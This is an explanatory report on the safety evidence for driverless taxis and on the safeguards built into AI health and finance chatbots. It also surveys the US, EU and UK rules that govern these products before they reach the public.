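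The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it far too low a standard. That average is the right comparison for estimating how a city's crashes would change if driverless taxis replaced typical driving. But a careful, sober driver who took a driverless taxi instead would gain less safety than the average suggests. Nobody knows how much less, because mileage records do not show which drivers were sober.

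### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's crash rate doesn't include dangerous mistakes that cause no crash, such as illegally passing a school bus. American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. By late November 2025, Austin's school district had counted 19 times that school year when Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, five of them after a software update meant to solve the problem. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. The Austin car that got the wrong answer from a remote agent passed its bus the following month. None of these cars hit a child.

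The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car contributed to them. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it misses cases such as a taxi stopping suddenly and causing two other cars to collide. It does not count delays to emergency services either. In March 2026, according to news reports, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

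Even a crash that does count can be hard to interpret. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child. It estimated from its own simulation that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles an hour. That may be right, but a very careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school.

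Recalls work better for a taxi fleet than for private cars, because the operator owns every vehicle and can update them without waiting for customers. In 2025, for example, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars after some had hit gates and chains across roads. But the cars share software faults, so an error in how the software responds to school buses endangers children wherever the fleet drives.

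### How much other operators publish

Waymo's safety record is weak evidence of how safe other companies' cars are. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system that crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The system is not a commercial taxi, but it has the same level of automation as Waymo's. Among commercial services, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, though neither company had driven much more than a million miles.

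Companies in the United States must report crashes but not mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found that operators other than Waymo published little or no mileage data. Of the 53 crashes in their data involving Amazon's Zoox, they judged ten serious enough to report to the police. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether ten is high for the distance driven. Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could intervene, so crashes from those rides don't show how the software performs alone.

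Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but a company with an unusually good mix could still have too many crashes.

Outsiders know even less about Chinese operators, because China has no public crash database like NHTSA's. Baidu said in late 2025 that Apollo Go's cars averaged one airbag deployment every 10.14 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo reports 0.05 per million miles when counting airbag deployments in its own cars, and 0.29 when counting those in any vehicle involved. Apollo Go's rate is therefore higher than Waymo's if Baidu counted only airbags in its own cars, but lower if it counted those in any vehicle. A fair comparison would also require data on how often human drivers crash on the same Chinese streets.

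### Is refusing a safer car under-reliance?

After the IIHS study appeared, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept human drivers' crash record (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). On this view, someone who turns down a Waymo and drives home relies too little on AI, much like a patient who ignores an AI's correct advice to call an ambulance.

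The harm from refusing one ride is far smaller, though. At Waymo's published rates, choosing its taxi over an average human driver avoids about one injury crash in every 65,000 five-mile trips. Someone who dislikes cameras in the car, or wants to keep a human driver in work, can reasonably decide that this concern outweighs the added risk. Refusing is harder to defend for someone who is drunk or exhausted and would otherwise drive, because their risk is well above average.

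Passengers can also reasonably refuse a ride when the operator has not published its safety evidence. If a company keeps its mileage secret, they have no good way of knowing whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

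## Do the safeguards built into AI advice products work?

Most safeguards in health and financial chatbots can make people more cautious, but few help them tell good advice from bad. In experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot's replies included a statement of uncertainty or sources. Making people decide before they see the AI's answer also works, but they dislike it. OpenAI has relaxed several protections in its health feature since January 2026, in two cases because most users were bypassing them.

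The table lists the safeguards a user may meet and how each can fail.

| Safeguard | How it should prevent harm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Reminds users that the chatbot is not a doctor or adviser | The same words accompany right and wrong answers |
| Referral | Sends the user to someone qualified | The user can't reach or afford one |
| Emergency message | Directs someone in danger to urgent help | The software misses the danger |
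| Clarifying question | Brings out missing facts | The advice comes before the question |
| Sources | Let users check a claim | Users don't open them |
| Stated uncertainty | Marks the answers that need checking | The chatbot is confident and wrong |
| Confirmation | Gives users a last chance to stop an action | Users approve out of habit |
| Human review | Lets a person catch the error | The only reviewer is the customer |

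### The decline of disclaimers

A team led by Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford used 500 health questions to measure how often AI models told people that they were not qualified to give medical advice. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that the share of answers with this disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, according to eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, so a chatbot could drop its disclaimers and still refer people to a professional.

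Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but in only 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where users are unlikely to spot a mistake.

The researchers estimated that the disclaimer rate fell by 8.1 percentage points a year (R² = 0.944, p = 0.028). Those figures match a straight line fitted to just four yearly averages, the first of which comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but disclaimers had clearly become rare by 2025. The figures don't cover the models people use now.

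Daneshjou and colleagues argue that even a very accurate model can't replace professional advice, and that leaving out disclaimers may mislead people (Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*). Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab has warned that people may trust health information too easily without disclaimers. But the study only counted disclaimers and did not test whether they change what people do.

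*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested such safeguards in an experiment, though not on health questions. The researchers gave 400 people logic problems from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered, saw a language model's advice with a disclaimer or one of two other safeguards, and answered again. The safeguards reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model.

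A general warning can make a user less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90 of 100 questions, and a user would get half of them right alone. If she follows every answer, she gets 90 right. If a warning makes her ignore 20 answers at random, she gets 72 right by following the chatbot on the other 80 and 10 by using her own judgement, for a total of 82.

Now suppose the warning appears on only 20 answers, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. She gets 78 questions right by following the other 80 answers and 10 by using her own judgement on the 20 with warnings. Her total of 88 is still lower than the 90 she would get by always following the chatbot. If she instead takes those 20 questions to a nurse who gets 19 right, her total rises to 97. Even an accurate warning may not help much unless the user can consult a more reliable source.

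### Sources and admissions of doubt

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) tested how people respond when an AI expresses uncertainty in its answers to medical questions. The 404 participants answered the questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

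This works in a real product only if the chatbot is less confident when it is wrong. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage test were just as confident about the emergencies they missed. A developer could make the chatbot hedge every answer, but that would have the same weakness as a general disclaimer.

Sources let people judge a chatbot's answer by checking it, not only by its tone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The South Korean pension experiment found no clear effect from adding a short rationale.

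An explanation comes from the same model as the answer, so it can be just as wrong and still sound convincing. A source can expose a mistake, but only if it is reliable and the user reads it. Someone who takes a row of links as proof of care may trust the answer more without checking anything.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a product so that people have to think before they accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who chose ingredients to replace in meals to cut carbohydrates. One version made people choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it and one showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did.

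The cognitive forcing designs that reduced over-reliance most also got the worst ratings from users, so a company that removes whatever users complain about would tend to remove the most effective designs first. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may do least for the people most inclined to accept an answer without reading it.

Asking users to record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice can also increase under-reliance. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading scans with an AI system. Those who recorded their own judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. A man with chest pain who has to type "probably indigestion" before he sees any advice may become more attached to that idea. An app could avoid this by skipping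 the step whenever a message mentions a danger sign.

In many laboratory studies, participants decide before they see the AI's advice, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing. People seldom do this in everyday use, so over-reliance may be more common at home than in the laboratory.

### Questions, referrals and crisis messages

Clarifying questions, which can draw out important facts that users leave out, are among the safeguards with the best evidence. Google's symptom chatbot, for example, was more accurate when it interviewed people. OpenAI says the model it offers free users has become better at asking for relevant context. But the models tested in CARE-Bench rarely asked for more information when they needed it.

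A referral works only if the person can act on it. Some people consult a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor, so "see your doctor" is of little use to them. When the phrase appears in nearly every answer, users also can't tell a routine suggestion from an urgent one. A referral is more useful if it states how soon to go, where, and which symptoms would make the visit more urgent.

The wording of a referral can also affect whether people in crisis use the services it lists. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on an online peer-support platform, where software identified users who seemed to be in crisis. One group received an ordinary list of crisis services. The other also received a short exchange about what might stop them from using one, such as the fear of the police arriving. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used a service. The result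 is self-reported, but it suggests that a referral can work better when it does more than show a telephone number.

The software also has to recognise the crisis, which ChatGPT's banner often failed to do in the Mount Sinai test.

### Confirmations and limits

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* state that the company's web-browsing agent always asks for confirmation before consequential actions, such as completing a payment or reservation. Customers can still approve a mistake, especially if they see so many requests that they stop reading them.

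Some large-scale evidence comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to people using Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. The browsers differed in both design and users, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much design matters. The click-through rates do show that many people will dismiss a warning to get to what they want.

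Some products also limit what the software can do. OpenAI lets Americans connect bank accounts to ChatGPT, but according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, this feature can't move money, pay bills or make trades. But separate apps that people connect to ChatGPT, which have their own confirmation steps, can make trades.

Customers can still act on bad advice themselves. OpenAI states that customers are responsible for their financial decisions and that ChatGPT is "not a fiduciary", meaning it has no legal duty to put their interests first. It also warns that the feature may count transfers, reimbursements or credit card payments as spending. A customer could then receive an otherwise sensible budget based on the wrong total. ChatGPT may cite the account data it used, which is a useful check because people can spot errors about their own purchases far more easily than errors about tax law.

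### When the customer is the human in the loop

Companies often describe a person who can reject the AI's output as "a human in the loop". *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on how well people and AI perform together. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

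In experiments where people working alone outperformed the AI, combining the two tended to beat either one. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better, because the person sometimes rejected correct answers. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no reliable difference overall. The experiments predate current chatbots, and many involved narrow tasks such as classifying images.

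Later studies fit the same pattern. In the Oxford experiment, chatbots that diagnosed well on their own did not help people choose the right care. Medical training doesn't remove the problem either. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group.

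Unlike those doctors, customers usually know too little to check the answer. They may also be short of time, particularly if they are parents with a sick child at 2am. Some cars monitor whether the driver is looking at the road, but a chatbot doesn't check whether its user has understood the reply.

Customers may lack the motive to check AI advice, even when it concerns their own health or savings, because checking takes the time and money they hoped to save. A frightened person may also want to hear that nothing is wrong, which leaves little reason to question a chatbot that says so. Human review protects customers better when the reviewer has relevant training, sees the facts behind the answer and has time to reject it.

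### What connecting medical records adds

Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched as ChatGPT Health, combines many of these safeguards. Americans can connect their hospital records and Apple Health data, such as sleep and exercise. ChatGPT can then compare a new test result with earlier ones, prepare questions for an appointment or take an allergy into account when suggesting a restaurant. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (Axios, 2026) described mixed reactions to the launch, with demand for personalised help alongside concerns about safety and privacy.

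The best argument for connecting records is that they contain facts people forget or don't realize are important. In the Mount Sinai test, measurements such as blood results greatly reduced needless referrals but didn't help with emergencies.

Medical records can also make an answer look better informed than it is. Austria (2026), in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, argues that suggestions can sound complete even when the underlying records are incomplete, and that chatbots should disclose what they base their answers on. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the medication list after someone stops taking it.

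The opposite error could be more dangerous. Suppose a woman's new hospital has prescribed a blood thinner, but she has connected a chatbot only to her old hospital's records. She hits her head and asks the chatbot whether she needs to see a doctor. It mentions her age and recent test results, finds no blood thinner and tells her to rest. Because the answer includes personal details, she may assume the chatbot has seen all her records and not think to mention the new drug.

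The risk grows when the chatbot offers information without being asked, because someone who asks a question at least knows what prompted the answer and can add what is missing. According to Austria, the feature has offered preventive-care reminders and updates based on connected data since November 2026. To test whether personal details create unwarranted trust, researchers could show people the same wrong advice with and without details from their records and compare how many follow it.

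### What doctors did, and what they don't do

OpenAI says it works with hundreds of doctors worldwide, who help write realistic health scenarios and the scoring guides for them. They assess qualities such as accuracy, completeness and whether the model directs people to urgent care when it should. Doctors also tested the connected feature before its July release. Every model in the GPT-5.6 family scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, one of OpenAI's tests.

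This work can improve the model for everyone, but it is not the same as a doctor reviewing the answer a particular patient receives. OpenAI's launch announcement also gives no error rate for answers based on connected records. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet people ask chatbots what is causing their symptoms, and connecting their records makes it more natural to do so.

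### How the privacy promises changed

In January, Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised not to train its models on personal medical data. An early OpenAI help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, extended the promise to all chats, files and memories in the health section. OpenAI has since changed the terms, most recently in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026).

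| Date in 2026 | Where and when ChatGPT uses health data | Training on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| January | In a separate health section | None from the health section |
| July | In any chat, asking permission each time by default | None from chats that use connected records, whatever the user's settings |
| September | For new connections, no request each time by default, except for sensitive actions | No change |
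| November | Also in unprompted updates | Chats that refer to connected records may help improve models, depending on settings |

OpenAI gave practical reasons for the first two changes. More than 70% of health conversations among people with early access took place outside the separate section, and more than 70% of users later chose to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. These figures show that the safeguards were inconvenient, but they do not measure whether the safeguards were useful. Up to 30% of users had kept the permission requests, and new users who want them must now find the setting.

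The November change matters more for privacy. OpenAI still promises not to train on the synced records or use them to target advertising, but a conversation about a record can repeat its most sensitive contents, such as a diagnosis or a test result. In July, those conversations were excluded from training whatever setting the user had chosen. Users who want to keep them out of training now have to make sure that model improvement is off.

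OpenAI says it deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects an account from ChatGPT, but details already in the chat history remain until the user deletes those conversations. ChatGPT can also save memories from conversations and use them later. The company says it doesn't sell personal data, though it may disclose it to suppliers, in a business transaction or when the law requires it.

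Outsiders can read these terms, try the settings and test the chatbot's answers with invented patients, but they can't see whether OpenAI has deleted a record from its systems or how often an outdated record has led to bad advice. OpenAI says it also runs exercises in which testers try to make the feature leak health information. If the company published the number of attempts and failures, outsiders could judge that safeguard. An independent auditor with access to the company's systems could check the deletions.

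## Which rules apply before these systems reach the public?

A general-purpose chatbot can advise people about illness and money without first passing any official test. The rules depend mostly on what a company says its product is for, so a company that sells software to diagnose disease or manage investments usually has to satisfy a regulator first. Rules for cars also depend on the maker's description. American carmakers can sell driver assistance without prior approval, but California requires permits for driverless taxis.

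| Product | What triggers regulation | What the company must show first | Who can refuse or restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering health questions (US) | Nothing, unless the company intends it for diagnosis or treatment | Nothing | The device regulator, if it decides the chatbot is a device |
| Software sold to diagnose or treat (US, EU) | Its intended medical purpose | Evidence of safety and performance that rises with the risk | The device regulator in the US, independent assessors and national authorities in the EU |
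| Chatbot answering money questions (UK) | Disputed, but the regulator treats it as outside the rules | Nothing | The financial regulator, if it changes its view |
| Investment adviser or robo-adviser (UK, US) | Advising on investments as a business | A suitable, properly funded firm (UK), or registration and disclosures (US) | Financial regulators |
| Driver assistance (US) | Selling a motor vehicle | The maker's own certificate that the car meets federal standards | The federal safety regulator, after sale |
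| Driverless taxi (California) | Operating without a driver | Testing, insurance and safety plans | Two state agencies |
| Self-driving vehicle (Britain, expected from 2027) | A feature meant to drive by itself | Technical approval and a self-driving test | The transport secretary |

Device regulators examine the product, but financial regulators mostly examine the firm, so a robo-adviser can get authorisation without anyone testing whether its advice is good. Bringing chatbots under financial rules would give their makers legal duties to customers, but it wouldn't ensure that the chatbots quote current tax rates.

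### Health: why intended use decides

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Companies can sell most devices in the lowest-risk class without a review. For devices in the middle class, they usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For those in the highest-risk class, they need evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials.

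The FDA judges a product's intended use by the company's claims, the product's design and how the company sells it, and gives much less weight to what customers do with it. A quarter of American adults told Pew that they ask chatbots what is causing their symptoms, but that doesn't make a chatbot a medical device. OpenAI's statement that its health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment therefore serves a legal purpose as well as warning customers.

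The rule makes sense for a search engine, which doesn't become a medical device just because people type their symptoms into it. Its owner couldn't reasonably prove it safe for every illness they might look up. The argument is weaker for a company that builds a health feature, connects it to hospital records and has doctors grade its answers. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026) points out that even lower-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its labels, claims or functions suggest clinical decision-making. A disclaimer doesn't settle whether that oversight applies, but the FDA appears not to have acted against any major general-purpose chatbot for discussing symptoms.

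Even apps designed to assess symptoms may escape review. Under a long-standing policy, the FDA generally doesn't enforce device rules against apps that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise on when to see a doctor. This helps explain how poor symptom checkers reached the public alongside good ones.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, which explain how it applies the law. One covers general wellness products, such as sleep trackers and fitness apps. It replaced a 2019 version but kept the policy of leaving low-risk products alone, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). The main change is that the FDA no longer plans to focus on wellness products that measure values such as blood glucose or blood pressure, as National Law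 Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains. This applies to certain wearables that take measurements without breaking the skin, according to Mondaq.

In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood-pressure feature was an unapproved medical device. The agency argued that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, such a feature can count as a wellness product if the company avoids medical claims. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to check that their marketing doesn't mention specific diseases or conditions.

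The same sensor could count as a wellness product if its maker promises fitness insights but as a medical device if its maker promises to detect hypertension, even though the wearer sees the same number. Someone who gets a reassuring reading from the wellness version may put off a proper test, although nobody has reviewed that version for detecting hypertension.

The other document covers software that supports clinical decisions. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some of this software from the definition of a device. One condition is that the software advises a health professional who can check the reasons for its recommendation, which rests on the reasonable assumption that trained users can catch more mistakes. The FDA now says it will also ease enforcement for some software that gives a professional a single diagnosis or treatment. Neither provision exempts software that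 advises patients directly.

Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe the revisions as more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA didn't seek public comment. They note that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, presented both as encouraging AI innovation. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) argues that the revisions add some flexibility without rewriting the policy. The second reading is more accurate for chatbot users, because the intended-use test that keeps most chatbots outside device law didn't change. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Makary also said the agency was developing a "new regulatory framework for AI", which could matter more than either document.

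### Chatbots that pose as clinicians

American states license doctors and therapists, and some now regulate software that imitates them. Since January 2026, California has barred AI companies from using titles, phrases or design features that suggest a licensed person is giving the advice. A 2025 Nevada law prohibits companies from claiming their AI can provide professional mental health care. Illinois went further the same year by banning anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

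These laws address false authority, which can persuade people to trust bad advice, but none sets a standard of accuracy for medical answers. A chatbot that says it is AI and then tells someone with a sudden, severe headache to lie down in a dark room would probably comply with all three. The Illinois law also allows self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot, even when people use it to talk through depression.

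### Why health-privacy law usually stops at the chatbot

The main federal law protecting medical information, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies only to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the firms that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. Many Americans, however, assume that medical information has legal protection wherever it goes.

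HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, limits what a hospital can do with a patient's positive HIV test result. If the patient types the result into a chatbot he chose himself, the chatbot company usually has no HIPAA duties, because it isn't working for the hospital. The same is generally true if he asks the hospital to send his records to the company. But if the hospital hires a company to run the hospital's own chatbot, HIPAA covers that company too.

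Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and the agency's rules require some health apps to tell users about a data breach. Washington State requires companies to get consent before collecting or sharing consumers' health data for purposes beyond the service a person asked for. In the EU and the UK, data protection law covers health information no matter who holds it, so chatbot companies there need a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to use it.

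For most Americans, though, much of the protection comes from the company's own terms. The company can change those terms, as OpenAI did in November, whereas a hospital could not loosen its privacy duties by updating its own.

### European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts with the maker's intended purpose, but it sets stricter requirements for purpose-built software. A program that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least a medium-risk device, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before the company can sell it. The risk class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and higher still if it could cause death. A symptom-triage app would therefore be harder to launch in Europe than in the United States, where the FDA often doesn't enforce its rules against simple ones.

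However, the regulation leaves a similar gap for chatbots. Its preamble states that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in healthcare. A small company with one carefully tested triage app may therefore face an expensive assessment, while a large company whose chatbot answers the same questions faces none. This gives companies a reason to describe their products as general-purpose.

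### Money: what counts as financial advice

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates activities such as advising on investments and arranging loans. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need its authorisation from those that don't. According to Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a firm falls inside the perimeter if it carries out a listed activity "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. Regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance gives information or narrows the options.

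Suppose a 58-year-old woman asks about her pension. Explaining that she can take some of it as a tax-free lump sum is guidance. Telling her to move £80,000 into a named fund because she plans to retire at 65 looks like advice. For firms that the FCA hasn't already authorised, the legal test is wider and can cover advice on the merits of buying a particular investment, even when that advice isn't personal.

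Chatbots can produce answers of the second kind. In lifetimes simulated by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 told people how much to invest and sometimes named Vanguard's products. Yet the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit because their makers haven't set them up to help consumers with financial advice or decisions. The FCA adds in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably be within its remit.

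Fatchett (2026), a financial services lawyer, disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, arguing that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". Fatchett asked several widely available AI models for specific financial advice. The law defines the activity by what a firm does, so it is odd that the FCA gives so much weight to what the firm set out to build. A chatbot company that charges a subscription also operates continuously and for profit. The FCA's best reply is probably that the company's business is providing a general assistant, and that a few answers about funds don't make it a financial adviser.

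That reply becomes less convincing as more people use chatbots for financial matters and companies add financial features. Mills treats the question as open and wants the FCA to examine how the business test applies to general-purpose tools.

In the FCA's July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering doing so, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. The respondents came from an online platform and don't represent all adults, but they are the people most likely to act on a chatbot's investment ideas.

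American law raises the same difficulty. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people in the business of giving paid advice about securities, such as shares and funds. It excludes genuine publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters that gave all their readers the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that answers a question about one person's savings looks less like a newsletter, but its maker can argue that it sells a general service. American courts don't appear to have settled the question.

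Even with registration, the Act covers advice about securities, so it generally wouldn't apply when a chatbot persuades someone to claim a state pension too early or gets a tax allowance wrong.

### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change personal finance by 2030. The review, published on 6 July 2026, found that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound". Mills drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Firms mostly wanted to know how to apply the existing rules to AI and didn't ask for new ones.

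Of those rules, the two that matter most to customers are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good customer outcomes, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for failures. Both apply only to FCA-regulated firms, so the reassuring finding has little bearing on general-purpose chatbots.

Mills also describes five levels of autonomy and marks where each set of rules comes under strain:

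| Level | What AI does | Effect on the regulatory perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serves as a tool | Works well |
| 2 | Works alongside the person | Growing complexity as AI begins to influence choices |
| 3 | Recommends, and the person decides | First pressure, because recommendations can resemble regulated advice |
| 4 | Prepares actions for approval | More pressure, as AI outside the rules influences decisions |
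| 5 | Acts within agreed limits | Possible mismatch between the rules and the firms with influence |

Many people already use chatbots at level 3. Mills's chart shows the regulatory perimeter under pressure at that level, although the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime still work well there.

The rules also put regulated firms at a disadvantage. Only about 9% of British consumers receive traditional regulated advice. To help the rest, the FCA has allowed firms since April 2026 to offer "targeted support", which Lewis Silkin (2026) describes as guidance for groups instead of individual advice. This lets a bank make a suggestion for people with similar pensions, while an unregulated chatbot can tailor its answer to one person's salary, debts and plans. Mills warns that this could harm competition as well as consumers.

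Mills's first recommendation is that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose AI outside the regulatory perimeter. The review would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and look at how people use AI, what harm they suffer and how the advice rules apply to conversations with AI. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter or leave things as they are.

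The timetable is ambiguous because one passage recommends conducting this work within three to six months and another recommends finishing it in that time. Six months from publication is 6 January 2027. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says in its summary that the FCA will carry out the review, but the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists it only as a recommendation for the board to consider. By early December 2026, the FCA did not appear to have announced a review.

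The FCA's public response has been favourable but general. Its chair, Ashley Alder, said relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been critical to keeping pace with AI, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*. A&O Shearman expected the regulator to publish examples of good and poor AI practice later in 2026. The examples would help regulated firms but wouldn't establish whether ChatGPT is giving regulated advice.

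When an AI agent spends or moves money, Mills wants a standard way to show whose agent it is, what it may do and how the customer can withdraw permission. Existing payment rules assume that a human approves each payment. Without a clear standard, a bank may keep asking the customer to confirm, which is safer but makes delegating much less convenient.

### Cars: self-certification and state permits

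American carmakers certify that each of their own vehicles meets federal standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before sale, and no federal standard tests how well software drives in traffic. The software may be on millions of cars by the time the agency seeks a recall.

States decide whether a driverless car may use their roads. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can also suspend permits, as it did with Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. Texas began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles only in 2026, and relies largely on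 companies' statements that their vehicles can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails.

California's permits don't apply to driver assistance, because a human remains the driver. Tesla could therefore put Full Self-Driving software in private cars without the permits that Waymo needs for its taxis. As with the FDA's intended-use test, the company's description of the product determines which rules apply. That is a weak reason to exempt driver assistance from the permits when so many drivers stop watching the road.

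Federal rules are stricter about cars without steering wheels or pedals, because some standards were written for cars with human drivers. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In August 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides in its taxi, which has no manual controls. The following month, the agency announced plans to rewrite several standards so that these vehicles would no longer need features meant for human drivers, such as windscreen wipers.

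The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill proposed in early 2026, would have raised the limit to 90,000 vehicles a year. It would also have required more proof of safety from companies than federal law does now. They would have had to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

### Britain's self-driving test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle will first need type approval, which covers technical and safety standards. The transport secretary will then decide whether to authorise it as self-driving. To be authorised, the vehicle must have a feature that its maker intends to drive autonomously and that can do so safely and legally.

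Most of this system is not yet in operation. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. A 2018 law let the government list vehicles as automated, but by June 2026 the government had listed none (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

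The main dispute is over how safely self-driving cars must drive. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought that standard too low for machines that never get tired. Others feared that a higher standard would delay cars that could already prevent injuries.

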